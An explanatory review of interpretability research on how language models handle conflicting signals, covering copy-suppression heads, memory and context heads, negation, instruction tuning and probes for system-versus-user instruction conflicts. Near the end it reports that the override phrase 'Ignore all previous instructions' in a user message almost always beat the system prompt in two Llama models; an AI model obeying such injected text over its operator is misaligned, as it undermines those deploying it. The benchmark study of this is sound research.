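Copy suppression accounts for 76.9 percent of L10H7's effect, according to McDougall and colleagues. To get this figure, they removed everything from the head except this mechanism. At each position, they kept only the contributions from the 5 percent of context tokens that earlier layers predict most strongly, and only the part of each contribution that lowers that token's own logit.

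They then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original ones. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If $D_{\text{reduced}}$ is the average divergence with the reduced head and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the average divergence when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by its mean, the share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 0.769.$$

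For example, if removing the head's direct effect changed the output by 0.0100 on average, using the reduced head instead would change it by only 0.0023, preserving 77 percent of the effect. That share rises to 88.1 percent in the one percent of cases where removing the head has the largest effect.

So the figure is not the percentage of prompts on which the head suppresses something. It covers only what L10H7 writes directly to the output, although that is most of what the head contributes. In the 2024 version of the paper, McDougall and colleagues report that cutting the direct path raises the model's average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while cutting the indirect paths raises it by 0.0016. The reduced head also keeps the original attention weights on the tokens that remain, so the figure doesn't test any account of how strongly the head acts. The researchers say they can't explain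 precisely when or how much suppression occurs.

### Why suppression can improve predictions

A model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives a probability of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. Training rewards calibration. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so confident mistakes produce a very large loss.

Suppose that earlier heads give a copied word a probability of 98 percent in contexts where it is right only 80 percent of the time, and that a single other word is right in the remaining cases. The average loss is then

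$$-0.8 \ln 0.98 - 0.2 \ln 0.02 \approx 0.80.$$

If a later head lowers the copied word's logit by 2.5, the word's probability falls to about 80 percent and the average loss falls to 0.50. The loss rises when the copied word is right, but it falls by more when the word is wrong. A head can therefore lower the correct answer's logit in almost every sentence about John and Mary and still improve the model's predictions overall.

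L10H7 behaves roughly like this. McDougall and colleagues found that it spreads the model's probabilities more widely and makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads do the opposite. They caution that better calibration may be a side effect, and that the head may instead have developed during training to cancel early, indiscriminate copying of words from the context.

### The smallest models that solve the task

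GPT-2 Small uses 26 heads to choose between two names, but a simplified version of the task needs far fewer. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on sequences such as "John Mary John", followed by a marker where the model must output the name that appeared only once. The task used six names, and the models had an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs or normalisation.

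A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 percent. A model with two heads in a single layer got every sequence right. One of its heads mostly raised both names, while the other mostly raised the correct name and lowered the wrong one. In an idealised form, their outputs add up to

$$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2\,\text{Mary}.$$

The two heads' contributions to "John" cancel out. Because the heads are in the same layer, the second can't be responding to the first, so their outputs are being summed and this isn't conditional suppression. A model can therefore exclude a candidate without one head passing information to another.

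Such a circuit doesn't require a head that first identifies the repeated name. Adhikari found that the second head attends mainly to the last name and to the name that appears once. Although this looks like a comparison of the names, a head in a one-layer model scores each name separately, so the score of "Mary" at a given position is the same whether or not "Mary" appears again. The names affect one another's attention weights only through the softmax.

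Adhikari also trained a model with one head in each of two layers, where the second head did use the first head's output, mainly in its queries and keys. Whether one head uses another's output on the same task can therefore depend on the architecture.

These results don't show that GPT-2's longer circuit is unnecessary, because GPT-2 has to handle varied sentences and learned the task as a small part of predicting text in general. Adhikari's training batches contained all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect score shows that two heads can store a solution but doesn't test whether they would generalise to new names or sentence structures.

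### Negation in newer models

Two studies from 2026 used negation to examine suppression in larger models. The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" creates opposing signals, though not a conflict between two sources. Most of its words favour "Madrid", while "not" requires a different answer.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions with and without a negation. When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

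They then examined cases in which Gemma 3 12B did switch to a suitable alternative, such as "Paris". They selected five heads (L25H8, L27H5, L31H12, L31H13 and L34H13) whose attention changed strongly when the question contained "not". While the model processed a negated question, they replaced these heads' outputs at the final position with the outputs from the question without "not". They measured the effect on the gap between the log-probabilities of the new and old answers, where 0 percent means no effect and 100 percent means that the gap returned to its value without the negation.

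Restoring the five heads shifted the gap by 21.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for random sets of five heads from the same layers. Restoring 256 selected MLP neurons shifted it by 24.7 percent. Restoring the heads and neurons together shifted it by 35.2 percent, which left most of the gap in place. The heads are therefore only part of the mechanism. The contrast between selected and random heads was smaller in Gemma 3 4B, where five selected heads shifted the gap by 29.5 percent and random heads shifted it by 12.0 percent.

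The selected heads don't all do the same thing. L31H13 normally attends to words such as "Spain" and supports the original answer. Under negation it attends to them less, so this support weakens. L25H8 supports answers of the right kind, such as city names, without favouring the one the model gives. When the model's answer to one question about a colour changed from "red" to "blue", the change in L31H13's output suppressed words for red but promoted words for black rather than blue. A head that suppresses the old answer therefore need not promote the new one. Yoon and colleagues traced the promotion of particular alternatives mainly to MLP neurons.

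L31H13 reduces its own support for "Madrid", whereas L10H7 suppresses a word that other components have predicted. L31H13 is more like a name mover in GPT-2, whose attention changes because earlier layers have altered its query. Its contribution is also small. Restoring only what it copies from words like "Spain" shifted the gap by 0.8 percent.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that suppression plays a smaller part than promotion in how Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B process negation. For the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", heads in the middle layers pass on a representation of "not amphibian", which promotes words such as "mammal". The same layers also suppress words related to "amphibian", but less strongly. Heads in later layers then promote words that often occur with "amphibian", such as "frog", despite the negation.

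To test the role of these later heads, Zhou and colleagues let them attend only to the first token and the current one. Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives the right word a higher logit than one wrong alternative, so guessing would score 50 percent. The researchers report the best result across all possible starting layers for the intervention, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

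The studies explain failures differently. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to the late heads that promote the wrong word, while Yoon and colleagues think the correction is too weak to overcome the support for the original answer. Both explanations could hold, since the model gives the original answer whenever that answer has more total support. The share of L31H13's attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent in Gemma's successful cases, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent in its failures. Yet when the researchers removed what the selected heads copied from those words in the failed cases, the model still repeated its original answer 94.9 percent of the time. Doubling the change in the selected MLP neurons reduced this to 58.6 percent.

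### Whether these circuits represent a disagreement

None of these studies found a component that represents the disagreement itself, as arbitration would require, and several of their results count against one.

The inhibition heads respond to repetition. Wang and colleagues tested this with prompts in which both names appear twice. In one example, a short extra sentence about Mary's good day comes between the trip to the store and John's gift of milk. The model then preferred "John" in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the figure was only 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the increase. The circuit relies on a cue that usually identifies the giver, and it works less well when that cue applies to both names. The signals the researchers identified mark a name or position to avoid, and neither encodes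 that two names are competing.

L10H7 fails the test of specificity because it also suppresses predictions when no other signal conflicts with them. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, induction heads predict the next token from the first copy, and no learned fact or second source favours a different token. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 opposes this prediction more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small.

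Copy suppression suggests that L10H7 should respond less when the prompt and the model's memory disagree than when they agree. If a prompt says that Messi plays football, both support "football", and earlier layers should predict it strongly. If the prompt says basketball, memory supports a different word, so earlier layers should predict "basketball" less strongly. Since L10H7 attends to words that earlier layers predict strongly, it should suppress "football" in the first prompt more than "basketball" in the second. A head that detected disagreement would do the reverse. McDougall and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and because they can't explain how strongly the head acts, it could still have some additional sensitivity to conflict.

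The best candidate comes from the negation experiments. Adding "not" changed Gemma 3 12B's residual stream at the final position in a similar direction regardless of the original answer. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted this direction at a single layer, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases, compared with around 11 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. But the direction could indicate only that the question contains a negation, which the model can get from the word "not" without comparing any answers.

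The MLP neurons that promote alternatives tended to favour similar candidates within a category, even when the answer to be avoided differed. This suggests that the model does not compare its candidate with that answer, since its choice of alternative should then depend on it. When a model's usual alternative was itself the answer to be avoided, the model was especially likely to repeat it.

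## Head interventions when the prompt contradicts learned facts

Researchers can often make a model switch between the answer in its prompt and the answer it learned in training by changing a small share of its attention heads. They have done so in models from the smallest GPT-2 up to ones with 13 billion parameters. These experiments identify heads that affect which answer the model gives, but researchers disagree about what those heads do, and the results don't show whether a model has any procedure for choosing between the two.

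### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Yu, Merullo and Pavlick introduced the test with false capitals and intervened on individual heads in Pythia-1.4B. When they scaled down a head that favoured the memorised capital, the model gave that answer less often. Scaling such heads up was less effective, and even then the memorised answer never made up more than 20 percent of responses. The heads seemed to specialise in geography, and the interventions worked less well on other topics.

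Yu and colleagues also found that models gave the memorised answer more often for countries that appear frequently in training text. Of the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, 17 clearly showed this pattern, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, didn't.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "context head" in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They first traced where each answer comes from in GPT-2 XL, using prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". At different depths in the model, they stopped the final position from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. When the model answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" in the later layers made "Paris" more probable, while blocking attention to "France" in the first sentence made it less probable. Heads therefore copy "Rome" from the word itself, but get "Paris" from information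 that earlier layers have added at "France".

Jin and colleagues then scored each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads by how sensitive the memorised answer and the prompt's answer were to it. They used the name "memory heads" for the top 5 percent for the memorised answer and "context heads" for the top 5 percent for the prompt's answer. The two groups mostly extracted different answers, and the researchers suggested that the groups' roles are mutually exclusive.

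PH3, a method for controlling whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt, selects heads by path patching. This replaces a head's output with one recorded on an altered prompt, for example one where a token for an unknown word replaces "Rome". PH3 then sets the output of the heads that most oppose the desired answer to zero. Averaged over eight models, removing the heads that opposed the memorised capital raised the share of answers giving that capital from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, while removing those that opposed the capital in the prompt raised the share giving the prompt's capital from 50.3 to 88.8 percent.

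Removing heads selected on capitals also worked on other topics, though less well. In GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of memorised answers from 59.2 to 97.9 percent for capitals and from 42.2 to 74.4 percent for official languages. Simply telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory lowered the share for capitals to 12.5 percent. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the removed heads may have other functions, and they didn't measure how removing them affects the model's other abilities.

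### Recalling a fact or suppressing a copy

A head can favour the memorised answer over the prompt's answer by raising the memorised answer's logit or by lowering the logit of the prompt's answer. Both shift the difference between the two logits in the same direction, so a head that only lowers the logit of the prompt's answer could look like a memory head even if it has no information about the fact.

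*Competition of Mechanisms* found that the most important heads favouring the learned fact in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of the prompt's answer. The model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96 percent of 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The heads that most favoured the false answer included L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the name movers from the circuit that completes sentences about John and Mary. L10H7 supplied 33 percent of the total contribution against the false answer, and L11H10 supplied 37 percent.

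All of these heads attend mainly to the same word, "Google" in this example. L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the false answer's logit more than any other heads in the model did, and they gave the true answer a lower logit than the average for their layers. Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. Multiplying their attention weights on the false answer by five instead raised the share to about 50 percent. The multiplication came after the softmax, so no other token lost weight. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised that model's share of true answers from 30 to 50 percent.

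*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* reproduced the main results and then tested whether these heads respond only to falsehoods, by replacing the false answer in each prompt with the true one. Both models gave the true answer less often as the researchers strengthened the heads, so the heads suppress copies of true statements too. GPT-2's rate fell below 90 percent when they multiplied the attention weights by five, and both models' rates fell below 70 percent when they multiplied them by ten. At a factor of ten, Pythia-6.9B's other answers were mostly words such as "the" and "also".

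The researchers also examined where the true answers came from when the prompt was false. In 62 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as "Toyota Corolla" contains "Toyota". With the attention weights multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71 percent of those prompts. Without such a hint, it gave the true answer in only 23 percent of prompts, and in 45 percent it gave neither the true answer nor the prompt's false one. Much of what looked like recall was probably copying from elsewhere in the prompt. Pythia-6.9B depended less on hints. Even without one, its share of true answers rose from about 30 to about 40 percent.

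Together, these tests make copy suppression the better explanation for L10H7 and L11H10, consistent with what McDougall and colleagues found for L10H7 on ordinary text. But the tests strengthened the heads far beyond their normal level, so the results mainly show what the heads write when they attend to an answer. They don't show whether the heads in an unmodified model attend more strongly to a false statement than to a true one.

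The explanation also doesn't cover every head that favours a memorised answer. In Pythia-6.9B, L24H5 favoured the prompt's answer when the answer was a location and the memorised answer when it was a language. These effects almost cancelled out over the whole dataset, with an average of 0.03 logits and a standard deviation of 0.78, so anyone looking only at averages would have overlooked this head. In GPT-2, the strongest heads varied in strength by topic, but each kept favouring either the prompt's answer or the memorised one.

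### Heads whose effects reverse

The wording of a false claim can also reverse a head's effect. Li and colleagues compared a single false sentence with a longer, coherent passage making the same claim. They knocked out heads one at a time in Gemma-2b and measured the change in the probability of the capital given in the prompt. The table lists the four heads that ranked highest with the single sentence.

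| Head removed | Change with one false sentence | Change with a coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Li and colleagues call all four heads context heads, although a head whose removal makes the prompt's answer more probable would normally count as a memory head. They report that half of the top context heads switch roles because two of these four reversed. This result comes from one model and one topic, but it contradicts the idea that each influential head is permanently either a context head or a memory head.

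They saw a similar pattern for whole layers. On prompts without a conflict, removing almost any attention or MLP layer made the memorised answer less probable, but with a coherent false passage, it made that answer more probable. The second result is weaker evidence of a change in function than it seems, because the memorised answer starts with a probability near zero when the prompt contains such a passage, so almost any disturbance can only raise it. This can't fully explain the results for individual heads, since removing L8H0 and L15H6 made the prompt's answer more probable even with the passage.

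To explain how a head can serve both sides, Li and colleagues constructed a model with two layers and one head in each. The second head can attend to the subject and write the associated fact, or attend to a token earlier in the prompt and copy it. Let $C_2$ and $C_1$ be its attention scores for these two positions, and let $C_4$ and $C_3$ be how strongly it writes the fact and the copied token. Because of the softmax, the model gives the memorised answer when

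$$e^{C_2}\,C_4 > e^{C_1}\,C_3.$$

For example, if $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$, $C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 2$, the memorised answer gets 5.44 and the copied one gets 7.39, so the model copies. If the fact is better learned and $C_4$ is 3, the memorised answer gets 8.15, so the model gives that answer instead. The head doesn't need to represent the disagreement in either case. Li and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training can produce such a head when a model learns both tasks, even though the tasks never conflict during training.

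The same model shows why the effects of removing several heads aren't additive. The second head relies on the first to locate the token to copy. Without the first head, the second writes the memorised fact instead. Without the second head, the model also can't copy, so tests that remove one head at a time would label both as context heads. But removing both also removes the second head's ability to supply the memorised fact, which no other head can do. This may be why, in Gemma-2b, removing ten individually helpful heads raised the probability of the memorised answer less than removing three of them did.

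### How JUICE controls the outcome

Li and colleagues designed a method called JUICE (Just Run Twice) to avoid this problem. It first scales each head's output up or down on a few examples, usually four, that include different kinds of conflict, and measures how the probability of the desired answer changes. It keeps only the heads whose scaling never makes the desired answer less probable under any of these kinds of conflict, then selects the few with the largest total effect, for example five.

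JUICE then runs the model twice on each new prompt. In the first run, it leaves the model unchanged and saves the selected heads' outputs. In the second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads' new outputs. A negative scale subtracts them.

In the two-layer model, JUICE saves both heads' outputs during the first run. In the second run, it subtracts the first head's saved output, so the second head no longer locates the token to copy and outputs the memorised fact instead. JUICE then subtracts the second head's saved output, which leaves the fact in place because that output is mostly the copied answer.

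Across six topics, JUICE raised Gemma-2b's average accuracy in giving the memorised true answer from 11.3 to 75.3 percent when the prompt contained one false sentence, and from 0.2 to 73.4 percent when it contained a coherent false passage. Accuracy on prompts without a conflict barely changed, from 78.1 to 79.1 percent. A version that made the changes in a single run reached only 59.4 and 52.7 percent on the two kinds of conflict, and PH3 reached 41.1 and 42.4 percent. The heads were selected using prompts about capitals, so these results also show that intervening on them works on other topics.

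JUICE can also make a model follow the prompt over learned facts. On five datasets where the prompt's answer counts as correct, it raised Gemma-2b's average accuracy from 45.0 to 66.2 percent.

The information behind a memorised answer can therefore remain in the model even when the model almost never outputs that answer. But JUICE doesn't show what determines which source an unmodified model follows, because the experimenter decides which source the output should follow, then selects the heads and scaling factors to produce that result.

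### Instruction tuning

Most chatbots go through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and suitable responses. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) found that tuned models were less likely than base models, which haven't had this training, to accept short false statements in a prompt, even though instruction tuning rewards models for doing what users ask. The paper compared base and instruct versions in three families: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B.

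The prompts used facts from Li and colleagues' dataset whose true and false answers were each a single token. This left 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Between 61 and 70 percent of them were about athletes. In the short form, a prompt read "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". In the long form, a passage supported the same claim with invented evidence.

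The table shows how often each model gave the false answer from the prompt. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in this rate for the short form when the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five context heads or the top five memory heads with their averages.

| Model | Short form | Long form | Context heads ablated | Memory heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 67.5% | 98.3% | −31 | +8 |
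| Llama, instruct | 26.3% | 95.4% | −10 | +4 |
| Qwen, base | 64.5% | 100.0% | −41 | +20 |
| Qwen, instruct | 22.0% | 87.8% | −12 | +15 |
| Gemma, base | 87.0% | 99.7% | −83 | +10 |
| Gemma, instruct | 36.9% | 99.2% | −34 | +25 |

#### What changes in behaviour

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to follow short, unsupported contradictions but does not protect them against a fluent passage. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that tuning shifts the output towards the learned answer by the same amount for every prompt. Suppose the false answer leads by 1 logit in the short form and by 4 in the long form, and tuning subtracts 2 from both. The false answer's share falls from 73 to 27 percent in the short form, but only from 98 to 88 percent in the long form, because its initial lead was larger.

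Tuning had some effect on the long prompts. Based on the rates in the table, the number of long prompts on which the model did not give the false answer rose from about 13 to 35 in Llama, from 0 to 93 in Qwen and from about 3 to 7 in Gemma. In Llama and Gemma, the odds of not giving the false answer grew less than they did for the short form, so a uniform shift doesn't fully explain the results.

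It's also unclear what makes the passages so effective. They repeat the false answer three to five times and end with a question and the start of an answer, while the short prompts contain the false answer once. The repetition or the format could matter as much as the invented evidence.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that tuning shifts some model families towards memory and others away from it. Averaged over six topics, post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3. In Mistral's Ministral-3 family, the share was 20.9 points higher in the instruct version than in the base version, and 5.0 points lower in the reasoning version. Pandere and colleagues tested the instruct models without the chat template, which normally marks the user's and the model's turns, so the same models might behave differently in a chatbot.

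#### What changes in the heads

Pandere and colleagues tested whether different heads become important after tuning by comparing the lists of the most important heads before and after. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of ten that share eight heads contain twelve different heads, so their overlap is 0.67. The average overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, while two random lists of ten rarely overlap by more than 0.05.

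The researchers call this gating, meaning that tuning changes the strength of existing heads instead of making new ones important. They had decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as high, so Qwen only just qualifies. Its lists of context heads overlapped by 0.67, but its lists of memory heads, which shared seven of ten heads, overlapped by only 0.54.

Connections between components changed more than the heads did. Among the 50 strongest connections, the overlap was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. These figures depend on the cut-off, since the ten strongest connections overlapped by 0.67 in all three families. The method estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of testing every connection directly.

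The study shows that mostly the same heads matter before and after tuning, but it doesn't show that changes in those heads cause the change in behaviour. On a scale from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head, the average head moved by at most 0.046 in any family. Earlier layers or MLPs may have changed what the heads receive. One could test this by inserting the heads' outputs from an instruct model into its base version and checking whether the base model then gives more memorised answers. Pandere and colleagues leave patching between models to future work.

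#### Why context heads have larger effects

The interventions provide better evidence that the selected heads matter. For both groups of heads, the researchers amplified the outputs, replaced them with averages or set them to zero. All 36 results across the six models moved the rate of prompt-following in the predicted direction. The researchers put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in $2^{36}$, but that calculation treats the results as independent. Setting a head's output to zero is so similar to replacing it with an average that the two results would usually agree.

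Replacing the outputs of five random heads from the same half of the model changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. The context heads had a larger effect than any of ten random sets in all six models, but the memory heads did so in only four. The two exceptions were Llama models.

In the base models, the context heads mattered far more than the memory heads, partly because of the starting rates. Base Gemma already followed the prompt 87 percent of the time, so removing memory heads could add at most 13 points, and it added 10. Base Llama could have gained 32.5 points but gained only 8, so a ceiling can't fully explain the small gain there.

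The instruct models' smaller drops also partly reflect their lower initial rates of prompt-following. Removing the context heads eliminated 95 percent of prompt-following in base Gemma and 92 percent in its instruct version, compared with 64 and 55 percent for Qwen, and 46 and 38 percent for Llama. The context heads are therefore nearly as important to prompt-following after tuning as before it.

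The structure of a transformer may explain the asymmetry. Only attention heads can carry the word "basketball" from the first sentence to the final position. MLPs at the final position can also support "football" once they have information about Messi, so removing five memory heads may leave much of that support in place. Pandere and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Contradictory examples in the prompt

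In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied conflicts that learned facts can't help a model resolve. In one task, a model must work out what a question mark stands for from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", and then solve "6 ? 3". The researchers made one example, such as "7 ? 2 = 5", follow a different rule, while the others fit addition. In a second task, models learned the meanings of made-up words.

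One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 points. The harm persisted even with seven correct examples and varied with the wrong example's position. On the arithmetic task, 81 percent of the answers that Qwen3-4B changed from correct to incorrect followed the wrong example's rule. The models made these mistakes even though the prompts told them to think step by step before answering.

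Probes trained on Qwen3-4B and three other models could detect both rules in the early and middle layers. When the researchers converted the residual stream into logits after each layer, neither rule had a substantial probability until the late layers. They therefore looked for two kinds of heads. *Vulnerability heads*, mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to a particular example and change their output when that example is wrong. *Susceptible heads*, mostly in late layers, favour the correct rule less when one example is wrong.

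Ablating either kind improved accuracy on prompts with a wrong example, but often only slightly. The largest relative improvement was 11.1 percent, from removing eight vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing five from the same model had no effect, and no ablation in Qwen3-4B improved accuracy by more than 2 percent. Removing random heads usually made accuracy worse.

Jiao and colleagues also checked whether the early heads influence the late ones. In Qwen3-4B, they masked the top vulnerability heads and measured how strongly late heads such as L30H29 and L31H5 responded to the wrong example. Masking the vulnerability heads weakened the late heads' pull towards the wrong rule more than masking random heads did. This is direct evidence that the output of some heads affects how others respond to a conflict, though it comes from a case study of one model.

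The late heads could just be relaying what the early heads supply. If the early heads carry the wrong rule forward, masking them leaves the late heads less of it to pass on. Jiao and colleagues call the late stage "conflict resolution", but their test for a susceptible head requires only that the head's support for the correct rule falls when contrary evidence appears, so a head that simply added up the examples would also pass.

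### Arbitration or a weighted sum

A transformer's logits are always a weighted sum, so any of these outcomes can be described as one. An outcome would count as arbitration only if the weights depended on a representation of the disagreement between the prompt and the learned fact, and followed a rule that holds when the wording changes.

In GPT-2 Small, the weights depend heavily on whether the two sentences have the same form. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* reports 412 true answers in 10,000 prompts with the pattern "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Changing only the first sentence, to the pattern "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", raised the number to 2,186. When both sentences followed the "Consider" pattern, the number was 45. The false claim is the same in all three versions. Copying by induction heads explains the difference better than a judgement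 about the claim, because these heads rely on repeated sequences of words.

Fouilhé and colleagues found an even larger effect from text unrelated to the claim. When they inserted 128 tokens of a passage about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital 93 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent without the passage. This effect was similar to that of a coherent supporting passage. In some other models, the same text instead lowered the rate, by as much as 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral-3 models. By contrast, a coherent passage supporting the false answer made it more probable in all 31 models.

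The effect of explicit instructions provides some evidence that models follow a rule about which source to trust. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to answer only from memory, its average accuracy in giving the memorised answer rose from 11.0 to 70.1 percent with one false sentence in the prompt. An instruction can therefore considerably change how much the model relies on the prompt or its memory. With a coherent false passage, however, the same instruction raised accuracy only from 0.4 to 3.7 percent, so the model wasn't applying "answer from memory" as a rule regardless of the prompt's wording.

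Jin and colleagues found the strongest hint of arbitration when they gave GPT-2 XL a true statement and a false one about the same country's capital. The model answered with the true capital 97.6 percent of the time. In those cases, it mostly copied the true capital from the prompt and no longer relied on extracting the memorised one from the country's name. Jin and colleagues infer that the attention layers can distinguish and select between internal and external knowledge.

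The true statement came before the false one in the prompt template, so the model could have reached the same answer by copying whichever capital came first. Reversing the order would test this. If the model still chose the true capital, a head might be using the remembered capital in its query and matching it to the same word in the prompt, which the attention equations allow. Such a head would detect that one statement agrees with memory, without necessarily representing that the two statements contradict each other. This would still be closer to arbitration than anything the single-statement experiments have found.

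## Probes and steering when instructions conflict

If a system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain prose, no learned fact can determine which instruction the model follows. A simple rule that the system prompt takes priority would resolve every such conflict. Instruction conflicts are therefore a good place to look for arbitration. Researchers have found signals inside models that predict which instruction the model will follow, and have changed which one it follows by editing activations. However, these signals may not cause the outcomes they predict, and some of the edits may favour a kind of output, such as JSON, rather than a source, such as the system prompt.

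### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector $h$ by a learned weight and adds up the results. With two possible outcomes, it gives one of them the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit labelled examples. Even when a probe is accurate, the model may not use the information it finds, which, as Barez and colleagues point out, may be left over from earlier processing.

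*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although a probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from these vectors accurately, but they no longer influenced the answer, apparently because attention had stopped carrying the count to the position that produces the answer.

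Language models can also contain a correct answer that they don't output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model chose the wrong value from several competing ones. A probe on the final layer still identified the correct value 73.9 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for guessing.

A probe's weights are also a poor guide to what the model uses. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is a signal of +1 or −1 plus a disturbance of +3 or −3, and the second is the disturbance alone. A probe can recover the signal exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its two weights are equal in size and opposite in sign, even though the second number contains no signal. If later layers read only the first number, pushing the activation along the probe's direction also changes the second number, which has no effect on those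 layers.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a gap of this kind in Gemma-2-9B. They split its activations into thousands of component directions, called features, and ranked these both by their alignment with a probe for true and false statements and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 percent for random features. The 27 percent figure is partly a result of selecting those features for their influence on the answer. The more informative result is that removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading most but changed few answers.

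### When the system prompt wins

Balp-Straffon and colleagues built their benchmark from 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about matters such as format, tone and tense. They combined each pair with 50 tasks, placed each instruction in the system prompt in turn, and varied the wording around both. With the controls, this made 114,800 prompts per model. All eight models followed at least 94 percent of the instructions when there was no conflict, so the instructions weren't too difficult. When the instructions conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10 to 96 percent.

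To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the same instruction won when both instructions were in the user's message. The table shows the difference and how often each model commented on the conflict or on which source had authority.

| Model | Effect of the system prompt (percentage points) | Responses that comment on the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 | 4.1% |
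| gpt-oss-20b | +20 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 | 34.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −26 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −29 | 5.9% |

Three of the models give instructions more weight when they come from the system prompt, two treat system and user instructions about equally, and three give system instructions less weight. The source makes almost no difference for Gemma-3-27B because its chat format puts the system prompt inside the user's message. Gemma also commented on the conflict far more often than any other model, so a model can detect a conflict without having a rule for settling it.

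Wording still affects which instruction a model follows. When the user's message began "Ignore all previous instructions", the two Llama models followed the system prompt in at most 2 percent of cases. A system prompt that claimed absolute priority raised the rate at which gpt-oss-20b followed it by 27 percentage points but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

### A signal that predicts the winner

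Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 percent of conflict trials, the lowest rate of the eight models. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on its residual stream at the last token of the prompt, using equal numbers of cases in which the model followed the system prompt and cases in which it followed the user. The best probe predicted which one the model would follow with 97 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 80 percent for a classifier that used labels describing the prompt. The best probes for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 95 and 93 percent.

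The method of building the probe made a large difference. The simplest method draws a line from the average activation when the user wins to the average when the system wins, and it reached only 81 percent in Llama, barely better than the labels. The best probe also corrects for how the activations vary within each group, as in the subtraction example. The directions from these two methods had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.022, where 1 means parallel. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would average about 0.012. An accurate probe therefore doesn't identify a unique direction that represents who wins.

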